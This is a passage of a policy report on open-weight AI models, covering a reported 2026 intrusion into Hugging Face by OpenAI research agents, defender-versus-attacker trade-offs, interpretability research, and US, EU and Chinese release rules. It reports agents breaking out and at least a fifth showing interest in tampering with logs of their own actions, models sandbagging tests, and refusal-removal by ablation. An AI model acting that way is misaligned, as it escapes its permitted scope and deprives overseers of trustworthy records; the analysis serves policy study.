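It is less clear that GLM-5.2 helped stop the attack. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* quotes Hugging Face's head of machine learning, who told CNBC that the company contained the attack "very quickly using this model". It also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read the reports by OpenAI and its outside reviewers and saw no evidence of significant real-time defence by open models. ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face mostly used GLM-5.2 to investigate afterwards, which fits the company's first account better. A language model helped detect the attack by sorting security alerts, but the first account doesn't name the model. According to noze, staff still failed to connect several warnings during the attack.

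A hosted model that didn't refuse the task could probably have saved as much time on the logs. Hugging Face was also unusually well equipped to run its own model, with computers and expertise that most hospitals lack. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Forlini that open source is the fastest way to give every defender the same capabilities as attackers (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). His company's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this claim, but it may still be right.

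Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American ban on Chinese models would have deprived Hugging Face of this defence. A ban would have ruled out GLM-5.2, but the company might have managed with an open-weight model from another country. The incident also doesn't show how much open weights help attackers, since the models that broke in were closed.

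### Who gains more from a powerful model

The companies that signed the July letter on open weights argue that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. In the version published by Nvidia, they add that openness lets many teams find and fix flaws. Dario Amodei, replying for Anthropic, thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example is biology, where he fears that an attack could be quick to prepare while the defence would take years.

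Wide access may help defenders against some dangers but not others. It is more likely to help when defenders can repair a weakness quickly, when one repair protects many targets, and when protection takes fewer resources than attack.

### Cybersecurity

Software is relatively quick to repair. By 28 July, nine days after the alert that led OpenAI to investigate, Artifactory's maker had published an update. Willison points out that the update's notes credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Anyone who runs Artifactory can install the update, so OpenAI's search helps protect many other users.

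But fixing one flaw may not stop a persistent attacker. OpenAI reported an earlier Artifactory flaw on 6 July and resumed testing the next day, after blocking the route the agents had used. The agents were on the internet by 8 July. Defenders therefore need to search for flaws as thoroughly as attackers do, which is a good argument for giving defenders strong models.

Open-weight models only partly meet that need. In the ExploitGym results published in May, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. No other combination of model and agent software solved as many as 15. A small difference in release date can thus mean a large difference in the attacks a model can build. Defenders who rely on open-weight models can match criminals who use the same models, but not an attacker with unrestricted use of a frontier model. GLM-5.2 was good enough for reading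 logs, which is a different task from building attacks.

The number of targets can help either side. A repair to shared software may protect thousands of organisations, but an attacker needs only one that hasn't installed it. Suppose 500 hospitals use the same program and each has a 99% chance of installing a repair in time. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them do so is:

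0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%

On average, five hospitals would remain exposed. Wider access to a model could therefore reduce the total number of successful attacks and still make things worse for organisations that are slow to install updates.

AI agents also lose little by failing. The co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, quoted by ChinaTalk, points out that an agent can fail ten thousand times and still break in on the next attempt. The defenders then have to examine what it did, as Hugging Face found. Lee recommends planting fake passwords and servers, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones and any attempt to use them is a clear warning. This defence is cheap, and a small organisation can set it up without an advanced model.

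On balance, wide access probably helps organisations that have staff to act on what a model finds. It does little for a clinic with old equipment and no security team, and it may give that clinic's attackers a better tool. Sherman wants policymakers to rely more on tests based on the experience of working security specialists. Such tests could compare how much a model helps attackers and defenders of the same network, instead of counting only the flaws it can exploit.

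### Biology

The conditions look much worse for defenders in biology. Amodei worries that capable models may help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. He contrasts this with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. American regulators authorised the first of those vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating much of the world took far longer. A vaccine maker has to test its vaccine on people, manufacture it and get it to billions of them, which takes much longer than sending out a software update.

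Amodei gives no test results to support his claim about the speed of an attack, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open releases. An attacker would also need to obtain materials and grow a working virus, and could fail at either step even with good instructions. Some defences are faster than a vaccine. For example, companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests, and governments can stockpile masks before an outbreak.

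These are reasons to doubt that an attack would be easy, but they don't show that wide access to a dangerous model would help defenders more. Even if every hospital had such a model, factories would still need time to produce a vaccine. Vaccine researchers need models that work well on viruses, and the protein models described earlier became worse at this when their developers filtered out viral data. But far fewer people develop vaccines than run computer networks, so giving vaccine researchers vetted access should be easier. The case for publishing the weights of a model that could substantially help with biological weapons is therefore weak, even though the evidence on how soon a model could do so is limited.

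Amodei wants models tested before release to determine whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Tests can measure how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work, but they can't easily measure how much it would speed up a national response, which depends on factories, trials and public trust.

### Research that needs the weights

Researchers can learn a lot from a hosted model by asking it questions and recording the answers. With the weights, they can also see what happens inside the network, change it and run exactly the same model again years later.

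Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) needed model weights to find out how models refuse requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they gave 13 open-weight chat models harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the numbers that passed between the layers. The average difference between the two sets of numbers gave them a pattern, called a "direction". Removing this pattern largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The study helped explain why refusals are so fragile, but it also gave attackers a way to remove them with little compute and no fine-tuning.

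An earlier study, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), looked for where a model stores facts. The researchers worked mainly with GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had published in 2019. They scrambled the model's internal representation of a subject, such as the Space Needle, so that the model could no longer give the building's city. They then restored the original values in one part of the network at a time. Restoring certain middle layers brought the right answer back. They used this finding to edit individual facts by changing the weights directly. They could not have done this through an ordinary API, which returns text but gives no access to the layers.

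Weights also let other people repeat a study. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a hosted model for writing code. About a hundred academic papers had used it. OpenAI restored access for researchers after they complained, but they could not have kept the model running themselves. If the researchers had used an open-weight model, anyone with a saved copy could still check their results.

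The Hugging Face attack raises a similar problem. OpenAI took the sensible precaution of shutting down the research model that led the attack and locking away its weights. It had METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate the agents' behaviour. According to ChinaTalk, they found that at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Outside auditors can thus do valuable work on a closed model when its developer cooperates. But other researchers can't run this model to check the finding, so they have to rely on what the investigators and OpenAI publish.

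Few university groups have the chips to study an open-weight model as large as Kimi K3 in detail, so they often work on much smaller ones. Their findings may not apply to the largest models, open or closed.

### What the weights do not reveal

The weights contain no readable record of their training. Stanford HAI's director, James Landay, calls publishing only the weights "open distribution" in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), because outsiders still can't see how the developer made the model or what data it used. The table shows what an auditor can learn from each kind of access.

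| Question | Hosted model | Weights | Weights, training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse a harmful request? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which part of the network produces the refusal? | No | Often | Often |
| Does an old result still hold for the same version? | Only until the developer retires it | Yes | Yes |
| Did the model see the test questions in training? | Sometimes, from its answers | Sometimes, from its answers | Yes, by searching the data |
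| Did particular texts cause a bias? | No | Rarely | Yes, by training again without them |

The Pythia models show the value of full access. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models trained on public data in the same order, with 154 saved versions of each from different points in training. To investigate gender bias, the researchers went back to a late stage in the training of several models, replaced masculine pronouns in the remaining data with feminine ones, and completed the training. The changed models showed less of the usual gender stereotyping than the originals. With only the finished weights, the researchers could have measured the bias but not tested this cause of it.

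Landay wants models to meet the top level of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. Developers would have to release the code, the tools and either the training data or a full account of it that outsiders can audit. He says anything less prevents researchers from studying how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions, checking how fairly it represents different populations, or testing new designs at large scale. He also argues that the main designs behind modern AI came from published research that other scientists could examine and improve.

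He is right that researchers need the data to trace a model's behaviour to its causes. But Stanford HAI overstates this by suggesting that without it they can only observe a finished system from outside. The studies of refusals and stored facts looked inside models without needing to rerun their training. Even with the data and code, testing a new design at a large scale is expensive. Landay thinks universities should build leading models themselves, which someone would have to fund. Stanford would be an obvious candidate for that funding, although universities have fewer commercial reasons than companies to keep their methods secret.

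For now, a researcher usually has to choose between a fully open model and a more capable one. An older, fully open model such as Pythia is suitable for studying how biases form, but much less so for finding out whether a frontier model can hide its intentions or attack a network, because it may not have those abilities.

### Private data and work without a connection

A hospital that sends patient records to a hosted model must trust the provider's security and its promises about storing data. If the hospital runs the model on its own machines, the records need not leave the building. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that organisations can fine-tune an open-weight model on confidential data and keep the data and the fine-tuned model behind their own firewall.

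Open weights provide this advantage only when users host the model themselves, since an independent host still receives every request. Renting a private server gives the customer more control, but the cloud company still owns the machine. Hosted services can offer protections, such as agreements not to retain data, which may be enough for ordinary business documents.

Keeping data on one's own machines doesn't make it safe from hackers. Hugging Face runs its own systems and employs skilled engineers, yet the agents copied private code and credentials. A small clinic with badly maintained servers could be safer with a competent host. Self-hosting removes the need to trust an AI provider but makes the organisation responsible for more of its own security. Its staff must also protect any logs of the model's conversations, since these may contain the same private information as the original files.

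A downloaded model can also work without the internet once its software and files are installed. This is useful on ships, in places with poor connections and on government networks deliberately isolated from the internet. It can help during a cyberattack too, because the security team may need to disconnect the company's systems and could then lose access to a hosted model unless it has a separate connection.

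Offline users usually have to use a weaker model. A laptop can run only models much smaller than GLM-5.2, so Hugging Face's success doesn't show that a laptop model could have done the same work. Lee's advice to test a model before an emergency is especially useful for small organisations. They could give the model old attack logs, disconnect the machine from the internet and check whether the model finds what their staff already know is in the logs.

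## Rules on releasing model weights

A government that worries about open-weight models can try to control who trains them, whether developers publish them, or who uses them afterwards. As of late 2026, the European Union gives most open-source models some relief from its rules, but not the largest ones. The United States leaves open-weight models out of its voluntary tests, and China has proposed export licences for the weights of its strongest models. All three face the same difficulty, because their laws apply to only some developers and anyone in the world can copy a published file.

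### Monitoring without restricting

The US government at first chose to monitor open models rather than restrict them. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported on models with at least 10 billion parameters that could seriously threaten public safety. According to The Decoder's *U.S. government advised not to restrict open-source AI models for now*, the agency found too little evidence to justify limits on publishing such models and said a ban would stop researchers and regulators from learning about the models. It recommended a permanent programme to collect and evaluate evidence and act on it, possibly by imposing restrictions later.

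A policy of monitoring open-weight models without restricting them imposes no obligations or costs on developers. It was reasonable in 2024, when these models added little to what attackers could already do. But if monitoring reveals a danger after a release, the government can restrict only future models. Monitoring works better if officials decide beforehand which findings would make them act, because otherwise each new result only adds to the debate over whether to act.

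The 10-billion line has aged badly. Qwen 3.8 27B, which runs on a laptop, has nearly three times as many parameters.

### The EU's exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The company must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A company that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties if the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use are public, but it must still respect copyright and publish the training-data summary.

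Many open-weight models don't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 rule out licences that require some commercial users to get separate permission. Kimi K3's licence requires this of large hosting companies, so K3 probably wouldn't qualify.

The relief also does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model against deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from hackers.

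A common rule of thumb shows which models this covers:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use at a time × training tokens

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3-32B, the training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU's limit. The largest open-weight models therefore probably have to meet nearly the same requirements as closed ones.

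Enforcement is harder. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a model, which works for a hosted service but not for copies on other people's machines. It can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is a serious threat to Amazon or Alibaba, which do business in Europe, but less so to a start-up with no European office. A developer can also try to avoid the rules by withholding the licence from Europeans, as Meta did with some Llama models, but this stops only those who obey the law. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall.

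### The American testing framework

President Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary programme in which companies give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August, officials presented the details to AI companies in a closed meeting. They did not publish the framework, so every account of it relies on unnamed sources.

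The accounts seem to disagree about which open-weight models are exempt:

- Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the framework exempts open models made by American companies.
- Bloomberg reported that officials had told American companies the tests would not cover Chinese open-weight models, in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.
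- Reuters described an exemption for open-weight models in general, in The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests*.

According to Ramkumar, the White House AI review framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, so open-weight models fall outside it wherever they were developed. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review leaves out US open-weight models") adds that an exempt model might still face review later if its abilities increase sharply.

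There is a practical argument for the exemption. A voluntary American programme has little power over Moonshot or Z.ai, and testing only American open-weight models would burden the companies that Washington wants to compete with them. Government testers can also examine any model once its API or weights are public. But under the exemption, the government doesn't request early access to open-weight models, which developers can't fix or withdraw after release. An August article in Tech Policy Press stated the middle position well, arguing that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

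On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on permanent testing of the most advanced American models. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, argued that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours. That is a fair objection to writing specific tests into law, but a law could instead require testing and let experts update the tests.

### Anthropic's three measures

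Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Testers would look for hacking skills, help with biological weapons and signs that a model might act against its developer's intentions. Weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. Amodei wants to use the tests to find out whether openness makes a given model more dangerous, rather than assume that it does.

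His other two measures apply before a model exists. One is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. The other is to deter large-scale distillation, which lets a developer build a better model than its chips would otherwise allow. Both are mainly meant to stop authoritarian governments from building the world's most powerful AI. He says it doesn't matter for that purpose whether they publish the weights, because a secret model that only the Chinese army could use might be the most dangerous of all.

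Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious chokepoint because, unlike weights, they can't be copied for free. But American policy has been inconsistent. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. On 16 November the department moved to restrict Chinese developers' use of such chips in data centres abroad. The Associated Press describes this in *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) as the latest step to limit the training of China's best models.

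Chip controls can delay the release of dangerous open-weight models, but they also delay harmless ones. They slow the development of a Chinese model for translating Malay as much as one for breaking into networks, and they have no effect on weights that are already public.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal for binding rules is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and has no exemption for open weights. A developer's duties depend on its size.

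| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model above the threshold | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years | Publish and follow a plan for severe risks; register; pay for a yearly audit |
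| Very large frontier developer | Had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the past three years | Pay a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety at least every six months |

The bill calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk when a model undergoes a "substantial modification", and it gives the release of weights as an example. A company that opens an API and publishes the weights two weeks later might have to publish two reports. This is sensible because people who download the weights can run the model without the API's safeguards.

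No developer would need permission to publish, however. The government could intervene only if the commerce secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning roughly a threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The secretary could then suspend a model for up to 45 days, and then for renewable 90-day periods. The developer could demand a hearing, and a longer suspension would need written reasons. The bill would make this the only way to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so a government would find it harder to repeat the unexplained order against Fable 5.

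A suspension would also cover fine-tuned copies of the model and, in many cases, later models trained on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Its penalties, up to $10 million a day and ten years in prison, would therefore probably not apply to someone who had downloaded the weights a month earlier and was working alone.

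Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent testing of AI, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. This criticism applies especially to open weights, because the model may already be on thousands of machines by the time the danger is imminent.

The threshold is a larger problem. ChinaTalk (2026) estimates that, as of October, the largest training runs behind released Chinese models had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the bill's minimum. The bill as introduced would have covered none of these models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools" and advise governments to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number. Under this bill, officials could raise the threshold by regulation,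 but only Congress could lower it or replace the measure, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

The size rules would also favour smaller developers of open-weight models. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, so it would fall far below the threshold for mandatory outside assessments, however capable its models were.

The bill is not law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues say Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would leave stricter state laws in force and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

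### A failed test and a foreign download

Suppose a compulsory test shows that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks by itself. If OpenAI had built it, the US government could require that the weights stay on the company's own servers and that only vetted users get access to the model, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of such a model in China.

The US government could order Hugging Face and other American sites not to carry the weights of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, forbid American cloud companies to host the model, and forbid American businesses to use it. These steps would keep the model away from many casual users. But Moonshot could post the weights on a Chinese site, and anyone who downloaded them could pass them on.

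Testing before release also depends on the developer's cooperation. Moonshot opened an API for Kimi K3 before publishing the weights. If a company instead publishes the weights on the first day, testers and criminals get the model at the same time. Hospitals and software companies can still learn from the tests what to expect, but the release can no longer depend on the results.

Amodei accepts that testing would work only if it were global and included even the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too, which is plausible, since a pandemic would harm both countries. Cooperation against cyberattacks would be harder because both governments have reasons to keep hacking tools for themselves. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, has suggested starting smaller, with a law that would let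 American AI companies and universities work with Chinese counterparts on shared tests.

### Bans on Chinese models

In July 2026, American officials considered ways to keep businesses from using Chinese models. Their options, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), included limiting government purchases, issuing cybersecurity warnings, and adding Chinese developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on that list. The White House preferred to ban specific Chinese models rather than all of them, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

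The Entity List is not well suited to this purpose. It mainly restricts what people may send to a listed company, whereas someone who downloads Kimi K3 receives a file that Moonshot has already made public. A listing could cut Moonshot off from American chips and services and deter American customers, but it would not by itself remove the model from anyone's computer.

A direct ban on using Chinese open models would bind legitimate American businesses. It could reduce their dependence on Chinese suppliers and would protect them if a model contained hidden flaws. But as Amodei objected, it would do little about cyberattacks, because criminals would ignore it. Anthropic has denied that it wants a ban, though The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. The report and the denial don't necessarily conflict, since a restriction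 can be much narrower than a ban.

A ban would also raise costs. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from 18 November, mentions that Airbnb's customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen and that the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. These companies would have to replace the models, retest their software and perhaps pay more.

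By mid-November the administration had not restricted Chinese AI companies and was discussing a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use a Chinese model. Disclosure would help customers who care about a model's origin, but the same rule would apply to a Qwen model that answers booking questions and one that controls a power station. A rule based on the model's task would be a better way to identify dangerous uses.

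### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes to add 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to the country's export control list. A Chinese company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that crosses any of three thresholds. Core technology includes the weights, the source code and the methods that make training or running the model more efficient.

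| Threshold | Released Chinese models above it in October 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 training operations | None; the largest used about a fifth as many | Misses large models that use only a few of their parameters at a time |
| 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen 3.8 models | A developer can stop just below it |
| A place in the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking | The draft names no ranking body and allows many kinds of ranking |

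The counts come from ChinaTalk, which also points out that the last threshold is broad. A model might qualify for its overall performance, a specialised skill, its safety, its training efficiency or how much people use it.

The two size thresholds miss GLM-5.3, which was the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, because none of Z.ai's models has more than 2 trillion parameters. It would need a licence only if officials ranked it in the top ten or applied one of the draft's separate rules on hacking. The parameter threshold will probably catch more models over time. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

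The same Bloomberg article suggests that the thresholds apply only to models trained on "important data", information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订* ("Revising the technology export catalogue"), treats such data as a separate ground for control. The controls would cover far more models under this reading, which ChinaTalk shares.

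#### What the draft leaves out

The draft doesn't cover technology that is already public. Chinese companies could also let foreigners use a restricted model through an app or API without a licence. Installing the model on computers abroad would count as an export. However, a company using its own foreign data centre could get a licence automatically.

The Ministry of Commerce also promises easier procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source releases. The draft would therefore still allow open publication in China, but it would give officials a point at which to stop a release, and they could later make the procedure stricter without needing a new system. Webster argued in August that Beijing could already stop companies from publishing weights and had evidently not seen the risk as unacceptable. Webster thought growing cyber threats to Chinese interests could change Beijing's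 view.

The United States asks to test closed models but not open ones, while China would require a licence to transfer weights but not to offer hosted access. If the licences became hard to get, a Chinese developer would have a good reason to sell its best model only through an API. Foreign customers could still use the model, but they would lose the protection against a sudden cut-off that a downloaded copy provides.

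A Just Security article warned that possible American export controls would force developers to check who is downloading a model, which would destroy the core of open access. An earlier American rule avoided this problem by excluding published weights. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 to restrict exports of some closed models' weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. China's automatic licence could also avoid the problem if a company could get a single licence to publish to the whole world.

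#### What is already in force

The licensing rules are still only a proposal. Comments closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the document a consultation draft. But since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way.

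It isn't clear whether publishing weights counts as an export that a company must register. The announcement mentions selling technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and letting a foreign owner take control of it. An open-weight release comes with a licence that foreigners can use, but registration involves naming a particular recipient, and an open release has none. ChinaTalk notes that the form also has a space for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open-source releases. The law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), considers the scope of registration unsettled.

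The draft rules did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. ChinaTalk had predicted that companies might rush to release large models before the rules were final. Moonshot's release fits that prediction, but it also came at the company's usual interval after an API launch.

### One release under every rule

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to publish the weights of a model that can break into a well-defended company network without help. The model has 1.5 trillion parameters and took 3 × 10^25 operations to train.

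| Rule | Would it apply? | What could officials do? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Yes | Test the model once they can reach it, and warn possible targets |
| EU AI Act | Yes, because training took more than 10^25 operations | Demand tests and precautions; fine the developer |
| US framework of August 2026 | No, because the weights will be open | Test the model anyway, without promised early access |
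| Anthropic's compulsory testing | Yes, if the model is capable enough | Block the release only with China's help |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | No, because training took fewer than 10^26 operations | Nothing under the bill |
| American ban on the model | Yes, once officials name it | Stop legitimate American businesses from using it |
| China's draft | Probably, through a top-ten ranking or the rules on hacking | Refuse a licence before publication |

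Only Chinese officials could reliably stop the release. According to Akin, the draft would ban the export of some AI technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. It would also require a licence for some tools that find software flaws. If officials put the model in the banned group, an automatic licence for open-source software presumably could not permit its release. But the rules seem to be written for specialised hacking tools, and a general model that also writes good exploits might fall under neither control.

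If the developer were American, China's controls would be irrelevant, and the current American framework would let it publish the weights without giving the government early access. Compulsory testing would make the biggest difference in this case, because an American court could enforce the result before anyone downloaded the file. The FRONTIER Act would still not cover the model, because it is too small. If training had taken four times as many operations, the developer would have to publish its risk assessments, but it could release the weights on the same day.

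Size is a convenient way to decide which models to test, since a developer knows it before training ends, but it is a poor way to decide which models to stop. A rule that used a low size threshold to choose which models to test, and then relied on the results, would have caught both this model and GLM-5.3 and let a larger but harmless model through. The tests would need regular updates, and a developer could still train its model to do badly on them.

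A government with no power over the developer would benefit from any of these rules mainly by gaining time to prepare. If the company opened its API before publishing the weights, foreign testers could quickly assess the model and warn hospitals and banks. Beijing might learn of a release even earlier through China's registration system, but Announcement 48 includes no arrangement for sharing this information. An agreement to exchange such warnings would be much easier to reach than a worldwide licensing system, and neither side would have to let the other decide which models it may publish.

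## Public money for open models and for computing

A government that wants more open models, or wants more people to be able to run them, has to offer money, computing time or a legal favour, because rules on release can delay or stop a model but can't make anyone publish a good one. The economic argument for this support is that companies publish less than would be best for society, because many users of an open model pay nothing towards its training. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) notes that investors have put far less money into open-weight start-ups than into OpenAI and Anthropic.

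In the United States the political argument is mostly about China. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, reports in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (October 2026) that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese ones had permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American ones. The paper also cites tests by Booz Allen, a US government contractor, in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. Although the think tank acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state, the tests are a good reason to want a second supplier.

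### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

A House bill, H.R. 10152, would require the US Commerce Department to promote American open models. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities*, a Republican member introduced it on 27 August 2026, and a subcommittee of the Energy and Commerce Committee approved it five days later. The full committee would have to vote next.

The sponsor's office summarises the bill in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The department would identify barriers to the use of American open models, work with companies to remove those barriers, and assess the risks of leading models from "foreign adversaries", including censorship, data leaks and help with weapons. It would also publish a comparison of the American and foreign models' cost, performance and popularity. The summary mentions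 no money for chips or training, so the bill might help American developers find customers but wouldn't pay for a new model.

The bill defines a "qualified" open model as one that Americans develop and make available. That definition will be hard to apply, because some of the largest American open releases of 2026 build on Chinese models, according to the Manhattan Institute. If such models qualify, the department could promote Chinese technology under an American name, but if they don't, many American start-ups would get no help.

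*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in a Chinese state-run newspaper, argues that the bill applies a double standard because it requires public warnings only about foreign models. China has an obvious interest in the matter, but buyers would learn more if American models had to undergo the same risk assessment.

### The government as a customer

Governments can also support open models through what they buy. Investors from Andreessen Horowitz, which backs start-ups that use open models, argue in Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI* that US federal agencies should release the AI tools they build under open-source licences whenever possible. Similar rules already apply to ordinary software. Since January 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, has required developers to write new custom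 code in public from the first day.

Publishing the AI tools that federal agencies have already paid for would cost little, and a city or a hospital could reuse them. But these tools are often just a small amount of software built on a company's hosted model, and publishing them doesn't make the model open.

An agency could require in its contracts that the software it buys work with at least two models, one of them downloadable. It would spend more on testing at the start, but could switch models if a supplier raised its price or withdrew its model. An agency could also promise in advance to pay for an open model that passes a stated test. The payment would have to go to the developer rather than to a company that hosts the model.

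### The ATOM Project

The ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project, a campaign that began in August 2025, wants the United States to have several labs training open models, each with more than 10,000 leading chips. It argues that dividing the same money among many small projects would leave none of them able to train a leading model. It also argues that relying on Meta alone was a mistake when at least five Chinese labs were releasing models as good as the best American one.

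The chips for one such lab would cost about $131 million a year at $1.50 per chip per hour, the H200 price used earlier. Five labs would cost about $660 million a year, excluding staff, data and practice tasks.

Ten thousand chips was still a reasonable number in late 2026, although a lab of that size couldn't keep up with the leading closed developers. The largest training runs behind Chinese releases took about 2 × 10^25 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's rated speed, 10,000 chips would finish a run of that size in 58 days. The lab would have ten months of the year left for experiments and further training.

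The campaign's supporters include the heads of Hugging Face and Ai2 (a non-profit that trains open models) and a research director at Nvidia, whose organisations could all gain from it. The Open Source Initiative could also gain from the policy it supports. Its *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backs a call for more investment made by a group of universities and non-profits led by Carnegie Mellon University.

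Amazon's release of Ergo has weakened the case for publicly funding just another strong American open-weight model. The case is stronger for funding things that companies rarely offer, such as published training data or careful safety work. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that developing safer open-weight models should be a national priority. A grant could support this without a new law on releases by requiring the developer to remove dangerous material from the training data, test a deliberately altered copy of the model and withhold the weights if the copy fails.

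### Trading an antitrust exemption for open releases

Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, which may make labs wary of working together even against hackers. Leading labs have asked Congress for an exemption that would let them cooperate on security threats, including the distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting the exemption only to labs that commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent tests. Anyone could then use the models at very little cost to taxpayers, though the labs would lose sales.

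The think tank says the released models must be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the labs' intellectual property. It admits that the range of models that meet all three may be narrow.

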